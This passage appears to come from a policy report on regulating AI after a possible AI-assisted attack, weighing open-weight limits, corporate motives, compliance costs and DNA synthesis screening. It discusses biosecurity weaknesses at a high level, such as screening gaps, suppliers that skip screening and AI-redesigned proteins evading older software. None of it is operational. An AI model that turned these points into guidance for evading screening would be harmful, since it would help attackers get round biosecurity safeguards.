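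The poorest countries accounted for only 4% of the estimated deaths, partly because their populations are young and perhaps because many deaths went unrecorded. An engineered disease might not spare the young. A group planning a biological attack might target a rich country, but the disease would spread beyond it.

This reply supports a narrow limit on models that help people make pathogens, but not caps on how many chips Brazil may buy for weather forecasting or a licence rule aimed at Chinese developers. It also puts an obligation on rich countries, because a government that gives up a useful model to prevent a pandemic can reasonably ask them for vaccines if a pandemic happens anyway.

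## Which firms would resist and whether closed-model developers would gain

Companies, like governments, accuse one another of using safety rules to protect a lead. If the law stopped developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, many people who now run those models cheaply would have to buy access from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks call this regulatory capture, in which the largest companies use regulation to keep competitors out.

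The charge against closed-model developers usually combines three claims: they would profit from a control, they ask for it for that reason, and the control is therefore unjustified. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

### Profit, motive and justification

In 1986 DuPont, then the world's largest maker of the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits on them. It was better placed than most of its rivals to sell substitutes, which may well have influenced its decision, but the ozone layer needed protecting whatever DuPont's motives were.

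A company can also oppose a rule that would make it money. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition. He rejected such a ban because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

His argument suggests checking separately how any proposal would affect lawful customers and attackers. Closed-model developers would earn the extra money from lawful customers who had lost a cheap alternative, while any gain in safety would come from making models harder for attackers to get. A ban on business use would give developers most of the extra money but add almost no safety. A worldwide limit on publishing dangerous weights could increase both revenue and safety, so Anthropic's profit would be weak evidence of whether the limit is a good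 idea.

A company's motive matters more when the case for a rule it would profit from depends on facts that only it has. Anthropic's tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 are easier to trust if a government laboratory or a competitor can repeat them. The profit is also a cost to customers. If a hospital has to pay far more for the same work, a government should weigh that loss against the deaths it hopes to prevent.

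### How much money is at stake

The House report's two main figures, a price gap of up to 30 times and open-weight models' 60% share of American requests on OpenRouter, come from a market that has changed very quickly. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models handled 63% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in early July, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

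A model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of revenue. Suppose customers buy 60 million tokens from an open-weight model at $1 per million and 40 million from a closed model at $30 per million. They spend $60 on the open-weight model and $1,200 on the closed one, so the open-weight model accounts for 60% of tokens but under 5% of spending. If a ban moved all the open-weight use to the closed model at $30 per million, the closed developer's revenue would rise from $1,200 to $3,000.

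In practice customers would cut back or choose a cheaper closed model, so the developer would gain much less than that. A thirtyfold price gap is also the top of the range, and with a fivefold gap open-weight models would already collect about 23% of the money. But the example leaves out how a cheap alternative limits what closed-model developers can charge the customers they keep, which may matter more.

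Open-weight models are cheap partly because anyone with servers can sell access to them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says that cloud companies such as Amazon and specialists such as Together AI compete to host the same model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. By contrast, only Anthropic decides who may sell Claude. The same paper reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model repeatedly and another may serve thousands of people from a single copy.

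Open-weight models can offer firms flexibility as well as a low price. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, and Uren reports that the company told the House committees that open-weight models gave it "full flexibility". A company that has built a product around a model it altered would lose that work, along with the low price, if it had to stop using the model.

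Investors seem to see a real threat to closed-model developers. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that shares in American AI companies fell after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at the time, which gave them more reason than usual to worry about cheap competitors.

### The July letter and the companies behind it

The companies most likely to resist limits on weights have already organised. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter that had 25 signatories. OpenAI and Google soon signed, and by 3 August more than 270 organisations, including Amazon, Meta and DoorDash, had done so, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) calls Anthropic the only frontier developer that declined.

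The letter argues that open weights let universities and small businesses use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and that customers who hold the weights can't become locked into one supplier. It accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but it opposes a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and a few closed models would be "single points of failure". It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for computing power and shared evaluation tools.

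Many signatories would lose money if the government restricted open weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and venture capital firms own parts of start-ups that can't afford the best closed models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open-weight models through their clouds. But Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, so these companies have a stake in closed models too. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its business model should discount the letter for the same reason.

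Nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, had already written to the administration on 22 July, asking it not to ban Chinese open-weight models. They argued that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few American providers.

The campaign apparently worked. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays New York Times reporting, senior officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After the outcry, they turned to making American models more competitive.

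An attack could weaken this coalition. The letter's signatories asked for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and deaths caused with the help of an open-weight model would be such a harm. The signatories also want different things. DoorDash needs a cheap model for routine work and has little reason to defend the publication of one that excels at virology, while Nvidia and the developers of the largest open models have more to lose from a limit on frontier models. There is already a small sign of such differences. Google and OpenAI signed the letter but didn't join the alliance Nvidia set up three days later to share open security tools (Shivam, *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*).

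### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

In his reply to the letter, published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for stricter controls on chips for China, action against "industrial-scale distillation" (copying models through their answers), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver.

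Anthropic would still benefit from many of these measures. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese developers that undercut its prices. Compulsory tests could also stop some open-weight releases, although Amodei says the results should decide that. He accurately denies having asked for a ban on open weights as a category, but Anthropic could still gain a lot from narrower rules.

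OpenAI's public position is closer to the letter it signed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), asks Congress for binding safety rules that apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. He adds that such rules shouldn't "become open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models are not at the frontier and compete on cost, control and speed.

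The reports about OpenAI's lobbying are harder to reconcile with this. According to New York Times reporting relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic both pressed the administration to restrict Chinese competitors on national security grounds. The Times relied on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, some of whom may have had their own interests, and it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI told the paper that progress in Chinese open models is an argument for a national framework, not against openness. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 23 July that he hadn't been involved in any conversations with the administration about a ban, though this doesn't rule out that his colleagues were.

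OpenAI could have signed the letter and lobbied without contradicting itself, because the letter leaves room for legal action against companies that unlawfully copy closed models, as American officials accuse Moonshot of doing. Still, sanctions on Moonshot would remove a cheap competitor from the American market, whatever their stated purpose.

If these reports are right, profit was probably part of the motive, but it can't easily explain everything the two companies have asked for, because some of it would restrict them. Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue. The version OpenAI endorsed in July had neither provision. At the federal level, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, whereas the evaluators in OpenAI's June framework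 could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would hardly need to offer the government a veto over its own products, though it might do so if it expected to pass the tests more easily than its competitors would.

### How controls can favour large companies

Rules most commonly favor large companies by imposing costs that don't depend on a company's size. If testing a model costs $2 million, that is 10% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.004% for one that earns $50 billion. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that a well-funded laboratory could absorb the costs of Anthropic's plan more easily than a small open-source team.

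Small banks show the same pattern. *Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2016) used a survey in which American community banks estimated their own compliance costs. These averaged 8.7% of non-interest expenses among banks with less than $100 million in assets and 2.9% among banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. The figures cover all banking rules. The banks also had a reason to estimate high, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

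Feldman, Heinecke and Schmidt of the Minneapolis Fed calculated in *Quantifying the Costs of Additional Regulation on Community Banks* (2013) that about a third of banks with under $50 million in assets would become unprofitable if they had to hire two more people for compliance. Their simulation assumed that the banks couldn't charge customers more or save money elsewhere.

Neither study measured whether regulation made a market more concentrated. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, did so for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, websites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely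 to keep large suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew. The overall increase had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted longer among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

A regulation can also keep new companies out, which current market shares don't show. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of the apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half.

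These results are a concern mainly for rules that apply to everyone. The GDPR gives very small businesses only limited relief, while California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put their heaviest duties on the largest developers. Compliance is also a small expense for frontier developers. A $2 million test adds 0.2% to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on AI. The same test would matter much more to a university or small company that adapts someone else's model and publishes the result.

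Licensing can also favour large companies because they already know the officials who grant the licences. A start-up with ten employees couldn't have offered the government the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised during the dispute over Fable 5. The November chip rule's exemption for American-owned data centres has a similar effect abroad.

Finally, a standard may require what the leading companies already do. If a law requires every developer to filter requests and monitor accounts, no open-weight developer can comply, however harmless its model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules which penalise open weights would privilege closed systems. A law could avoid this by prescribing a result, for instance that a model must not give a novice significant help in making a pathogen. A closed-model developer could meet that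 requirement with filters, and an open-weight developer could meet it by leaving the dangerous material out of the training data. Some open-weight developers would still fail, but because of what their models can do rather than because they release the weights.

### How controls can hurt closed-model developers

Liability would probably fall on closed-model developers first, because they keep logs, have money, and have a local address. The lawsuits against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge are an early example.

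Closed-model developers are also the only ones whose models a government can shut off. While the June order kept Fable 5 off the market, customers could still use Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. A business that needs a model every day may decide that it is safer to run a slightly weaker one on its own servers.

The largest developers would also have duties that their smaller competitors would not, such as obtaining the licensed verifier's judgement that the FRONTIER Act would require. The federal government's voluntary safety reviews exclude open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who said the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". So in late 2026 existing American rules put more work on closed-model developers than on the Chinese companies that undercut them.

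### Who would gain from each measure

| Measure | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, compared with smaller clouds | Small clouds, marketplaces for spare chips, and start-ups that rent chips to run their own models |
| Mandatory safeguards on hosted models | Open-weight developers, and companies that test and audit models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and smaller closed-model developers if the law doesn't exempt them |
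| Limits on releasing weights | OpenAI and Anthropic | Open-weight developers such as Meta, Mistral and Moonshot, the hosts of their models, and businesses that use them |
| Extending Resolution 1540 | Companies that already follow strict national rules | Companies in countries with few rules |

Customer checks would change the balance between open and closed models only slightly. A start-up that rents servers to run Kimi K3 would have to show documents, while one that pays to use Claude would not, but for most customers this is a small nuisance. The checks would affect the cloud market more. The three largest cloud companies are best prepared for them, though even they worry about losing customers to foreign clouds.

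Mandatory safeguards would probably push some business towards open-weight models. Mishcon de Reya says that authorised security testers already use them because closed models refuse to reproduce attacks. Stricter filters would create the same problem for more professions. Closed-model developers would then have a commercial reason to demand equal rules for open weights. Equal rules might also be justified, since attackers can switch models as easily as legitimate users can. MacCarthy, who does not sell a model, argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish its weights.

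Closed-model developers would profit most clearly from a limit on releasing weights, but how much depends on its scope. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) says that a ban on cutting-edge Chinese models could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. American open-weight developers would also gain some of the Chinese models' users, though the Manhattan Institute notes that several of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models and might fall under the ban. A limit covering every country's models would leave closed-model developers with no open-weight competitors above the threshold it set. Google would have mixed interests in either case, because it sells closed models, publishes the open Gemma models and rents out servers for both.

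A government could use liability to get much the same effect as a ban. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes a draft executive order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches involving the Chinese models they host. Hosts earn thin margins on these models, so many would probably drop them, as banks drop risky customers.

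Under Resolution 1540, which firms gained would depend on the laws each country wrote. Companies that sell in many countries usually prefer similar rules everywhere, and Lehane says OpenAI will advocate compatible international standards. A developer in a country with no testing laboratory might have to send its model abroad for approval, which would take time and might expose its secrets.

### Ways to limit the advantage

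Capability thresholds have the widest support of any remedy. Amodei, Lehane and Mishcon de Reya all favour rules that apply only to models above some level of capability. This would protect most companies that now use cheap open models for routine work. Mishcon de Reya adds that AI laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone, which seems right, since a leading developer could suggest a level just above its competitors' harmless models or just below their best ones.

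An exemption based on a company's size has a worse flaw, because a small company can publish a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with little revenue would escape the yearly audit however capable its model was. DeepSeek's V3 showed that a model built on a low budget can still be capable. It makes sense to exempt small companies from paperwork, but exempting them from the test for biological capability would leave open the route an attacker is most likely to use.

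Public testing could reduce this conflict. A government laboratory would test any model above the capability threshold, charge little or nothing, and publish its methods and results while keeping the test questions secret. A small developer would then face the same standard as OpenAI without having to hire its own virologists. The House report recommends shared evaluation facilities as part of a national open-weight initiative, which would also include public computing power and "lawful access" to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Companies that oppose most other controls also asked for shared evaluation tools in the July letter.

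The main danger is a backlog of models waiting to be tested. OpenAI can sell its existing models during a three-month wait, but a start-up with one product may run out of money. A law could set a deadline after which the developer may publish without a result. In the months after an attack, however, few officials would want weights released because their laboratory had too few staff to finish the tests, and legislators might well remove the deadline.

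The leading American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without fear of prosecution for collusion. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that any developer using the safe harbour be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. Customers would get American models at prices close to the cost of computing, and developers could plan around the release dates.

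The proposal addresses entrenchment more directly than the other remedies because it adds competitors instead of just sparing existing ones. But it has to define "capable", because a developer's good open models may take customers from its closed ones, so it would want to publish the weakest version the law allowed. Requiring developers to match the best Chinese open-weight model might solve this, but a model that strong could fail the risk evaluation. The institute admits that the range between too weak and too dangerous may be narrow. The safe harbour would also let the largest companies meet to discuss their competitors, and Congress would have to bar them from discussing prices and customers.

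Anyone who wants open releases in return for the safe harbour would do better to settle the terms before an attack. After an attack with an open-weight model, a promise to publish more weights would be very hard to get through Congress, even with risk evaluations attached. The developers could also expect to get the safe harbour without giving anything in return, because legislators would want them to share information about attackers at once.

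## Controls on AI compared with controls on the materials for an attack

After an AI-enabled attack, a government might regulate AI because it was the new and noticeable part, even if most would-be attackers fail at something else, such as getting the materials for a biological attack or making them work in a laboratory. Whether regulating AI would be a mistake depends on how much AI helps at each step and how well a government can control the materials.

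### Why attention would go to AI

After the Las Vegas bombing of January 2025, the sheriff called the bomber's use of ChatGPT a "game-changer". The chatbot was an obvious choice for the headlines because it was new and bombings were not. Voters worry most about dangers they can easily picture, and legislators respond to worried voters. In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein described how this process can reinforce itself. Each report makes a danger easier to imagine, which creates demand for more reports and eventually for a law.

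Legislators may pass a law before anyone knows what caused the disaster that prompted it. TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board, and many people assumed that terrorists had bombed it. Within two months, a presidential commission had recommended stricter airport security. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded.

AI developers are also easy to find. Millions of people use their products, and a congressional committee can call their chief executives to a hearing, whereas few voters could name a company that makes DNA to order. After an attack with home-made explosives, the developer of the chatbot the attacker used may be the only well-known company to blame.

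The Palm Springs bombing of May 2025 shows how little attention the materials for an attack can get. Prosecutors said a second man had shipped the bomber large amounts of a fertiliser ingredient often used in bombs. In 2007 Congress had told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of the ingredient. The department proposed a rule in 2011 but doesn't appear to have finished it, even after the bombing. The European Union bars the general public from buying the chemical in concentrated form.

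Congress has several draft bills on AI, and since January 2026 it has also had one on DNA orders. After a biological attack, legislators could take up either kind, so having bills ready would give controls on AI less of an advantage than it used to.

Regulating AI because it is noticeable isn't always a mistake. If AI is what has changed, it may be why attacks are becoming more common. Even then, controlling something else, such as the materials for an attack, may be a better way to stop the increase.

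### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Another 32,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and cleaning the postal buildings cost over $200 million.

In 1996, after an Ohio man ordered plague bacteria by post, Congress passed a law regulating shipments of dangerous pathogens between laboratories. Laboratories that only kept such pathogens didn't have to register. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime for some people to possess them, including felons and most citizens of countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. A second act, in June 2002, required laboratories that kept them to register and the FBI to check everyone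 with access against criminal and terrorism records.

In the anthrax case, Congress did regulate the materials. People had noticed the anthrax itself, and nothing like a chatbot distracted them from it. However, many people suspected foreign terrorists, and Congress wrote the rules mainly to keep outsiders out.

The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's main biodefence laboratory who had worked with anthrax for decades. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the new rules would not have stopped the attack, because Ivins was authorised to use the anthrax. He kept his access for several years after the background checks began. In 2012, eleven years after the letters, the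 government required continuing assessments of people who handle the most dangerous pathogens.

Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured the effect on research in a 2010 study of papers about anthrax and Ebola. They found more papers and more authors after 2002, presumably because the government was spending much more on biodefence. But funding per paper rose two- to fivefold. Some of the increase may have paid for new laboratories instead of compliance. The rise in authors also suggests more people were working with these pathogens, which would mean more potential insiders.

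### What AI adds in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. All participants could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

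Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

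Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, though they put the probability that it helped at 85.5%.

The trial was too small to rule out a significant effect on the whole sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An industry body set up by AI developers helped pay for the trial, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

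Participants got usable instructions for growing cells from the models, but when they had to assemble DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later read the participants' conversations and found frequent incorrect advice. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, this suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. A better model could remove the barrier of bad advice, but a beginner would still lack hands-on skill.

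It is risky to apply the trial's results to the models of late 2026, because most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. Anthropic could rule out meaningful help to skilled users from its 2025 models, but not from its current ones. Tests that developers publish with their models suggest that novices gain the most from AI, while people with some biological training probably get furthest with it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

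The gains are much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. But good test scores may not carry over to the laboratory. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

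Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and DNA fragments that a supplier had already made. Their 1.4-fold estimate therefore does not measure how much AI would help someone who had to buy the DNA.

### An illustration with four steps

An attacker has to get through every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Active Site, which ran the trial, uses the same reasoning in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* to explain why one or two lucky participants could have changed the result for all three core tasks combined.

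The table applies this to a hypothetical biological attack. The starting probabilities are invented, and the example assumes that AI gives the same 1.4-fold gain at every step it affects, although the trial measured only laboratory tasks.

| Case | Planning | Materials | Production | Delivery | Successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 18 |
| AI helps with production only | 30% | 20% | 14% | 30% | 25 |
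| AI helps with every step | 42% | 28% | 14% | 42% | 69 |
| AI helps with every step, but checks stop nine in ten who would have got the materials | 42% | 2.8% | 14% | 42% | 7 |
| AI helps with every step, but nobody can get the materials | 42% | 0% | 14% | 42% | 0 |

Four modest gains make the attack about 3.8 times as likely to succeed (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). Perfect safeguards on AI would remove that gain and bring the number of successes from 69 back to 18, but no lower. Checks on materials could reduce it further because they also stop attackers who don't use AI. In this example, checks that stopped 74% of the people who would otherwise have got the materials would cancel the gain from AI.

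The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. Across the trial's interval, AI help at every step would produce between 5 and about 850 successes in 10,000 attempts. The example also assumes that the steps are independent, but someone skilled enough to produce a pathogen is probably better than average at getting the materials.

Materials are also easier to control than AI models after an attack. A person who has downloaded a model can keep using it after a ban, but a person who needs new DNA usually has to order it. Screening of orders that begins after an attack can therefore still stop the next attacker, unless that attacker already has the materials or a machine that makes them.

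### How a supplier checks a DNA order

Laboratories order custom DNA and RNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Gene synthesis screening adds two checks before the supplier fills the order. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the sequence. Most orders need no further review. If the software flags one, an employee may ask the customer about the project and then fill, delay or refuse the order.

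A match doesn't mean the customer is dangerous. A vaccine researcher may need a gene from a dangerous virus, and some harmless organisms have genes that resemble harmful ones. The customer check lets the supplier fill the researcher's order but refuse the same order from a stranger with no laboratory. This check is easier to apply than a filter on a chatbot because the supplier knows exactly what the customer wants and has time to ask questions before shipping.

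The hard part is deciding which sequences are dangerous. Older software looks for sequences that resemble known threats. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some proteins that AI had redesigned could get past it in computer tests. They hadn't shown that the proteins would be harmful, and screening companies had sent out fixes before the paper appeared. Regulators have begun to ask for software that also checks what a sequence does. Ram (2026) points out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that an American standard of this kind was due to take effect on 13 October 2026, but the promised guidance on how to meet it had not come out.

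### What the law requires

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) shows that American rules on screening grew out of a series of reactions. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which proved that somebody could build a virus without a sample. Private groups started work on safeguards, and several large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen voluntarily. Under the federal government's 2024 framework, researchers with federal life-science grants were to buy only from suppliers that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

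The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the president's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
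- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers checked stretches of 200 nucleotides and could choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, though they can work offline under limited conditions.

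The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A federal grant recipient that breaks it can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But a private company or individual that takes no federal money doesn't have to buy from a certified supplier, and a supplier that serves only such customers doesn't have to screen.

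The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on 29 January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. The bill would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Cotton's office. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a narrower House bill from August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat. Neither bill had become law when NTI published its article on 12 November, and either will lapse if it hasn't passed by early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and get the result passed early in the new Congress.

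The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026), but the proposal did not appear to have taken effect by early December 2026. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen. An attack in either place could therefore speed up an existing plan.

### What screening would miss

The November policy leaves several gaps even for federally funded research. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomes the policy but thinks a determined attacker could get around the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the machine rules cover only new machines and that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress,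 but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part on time.

The policy also applies only in the United States. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Their share of orders could be quite different, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. The article proposes adding screening to the US–China talks on AI, because it would be a small burden for both countries and neither has a strong reason to object. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests an approach that needs no agreement between countries. If the United States let only suppliers that screen orders sell to American customers, foreign companies might adopt the same checks to keep the business.

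Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund the laboratory trial, set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught the sequence, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. That is close to the 74% that would cancel AI's contribution in the illustration. An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would succeed much more often, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find.

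Screening would not have stopped the anthrax letters if the FBI was right about Ivins, since he already had the bacteria. It also does nothing about guns, which killed the victims in Tumbler Ridge, or ordinary explosives, which killed the victims in Delhi.

### The AI companies' letter

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter, published on 3 June 2026, asking Congress to make nucleic acid synthesis screening compulsory (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). The full text, in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calls for suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check both sequences and customers, and for suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the first check.

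The signatories accept that the evidence on how much AI now contributes to biological threats is "genuinely mixed". They argue that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI. The list of signatories supports this argument, since it includes Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for his scepticism about claims for AI, as well as biologists, former security officials and executives of companies that make DNA.

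The letter proposes no requirements for AI developers, and ChinaTalk observes that DNA suppliers bear most of the cost of screening. Altman, Amodei and the other AI executives were supporting a rule that other companies would pay for. That is a reason to doubt that screening alone would be enough, but not a reason to oppose it. Some DNA suppliers also want the rule, partly because suppliers that already screen have to compete with others that save money by not screening.

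The letter also shows that attention to AI doesn't have to distract legislators from controls on materials. Scientists had recognised the danger from synthetic DNA for two decades without getting a law, and worries about AI have given them famous allies. After an AI-assisted biological attack, those allies would have even more reason to point Congress to the Cotton–Klobuchar bill, because it would give legislators something to pass other than a restriction on AI.

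### When controls on AI would still matter

In the illustration, AI that helps with one step raises the number of successes from 18 to 25, while AI that helps with all four raises it to 69. The case for controlling AI is therefore stronger if the same model can help an attacker with every step from planning to delivery. One refusal or closed account could then affect several steps, although the attacker might switch to another model.

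The balance could also change if machines take over more of the laboratory work. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and used it to test more than 36,000 combinations of ingredients. This cut the cost of making a common test protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. If such systems become widely available, a beginner's lack of laboratory skill will be less of an obstacle to an attack. Governments could then require laboratories that run experiments for remote customers to verify those customers, as DNA suppliers do.

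Governments can't realistically control the materials for many attacks. They can't ask everyone who rents a van to explain why, and many countries already have strict gun laws that some attackers get round. An AI developer that notices somebody planning such an attack may be able to warn the police when no shop would have had reason to.

A cyberattack needs hardly any materials. The attacker has to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and run the code, and a capable AI agent may be able to do all three. Controls on AI would therefore matter much more than they do in biology. The closest equivalent to a control on materials would be to fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them, which was the purpose of giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview. A hospital that hasn't installed the fix would still be vulnerable.
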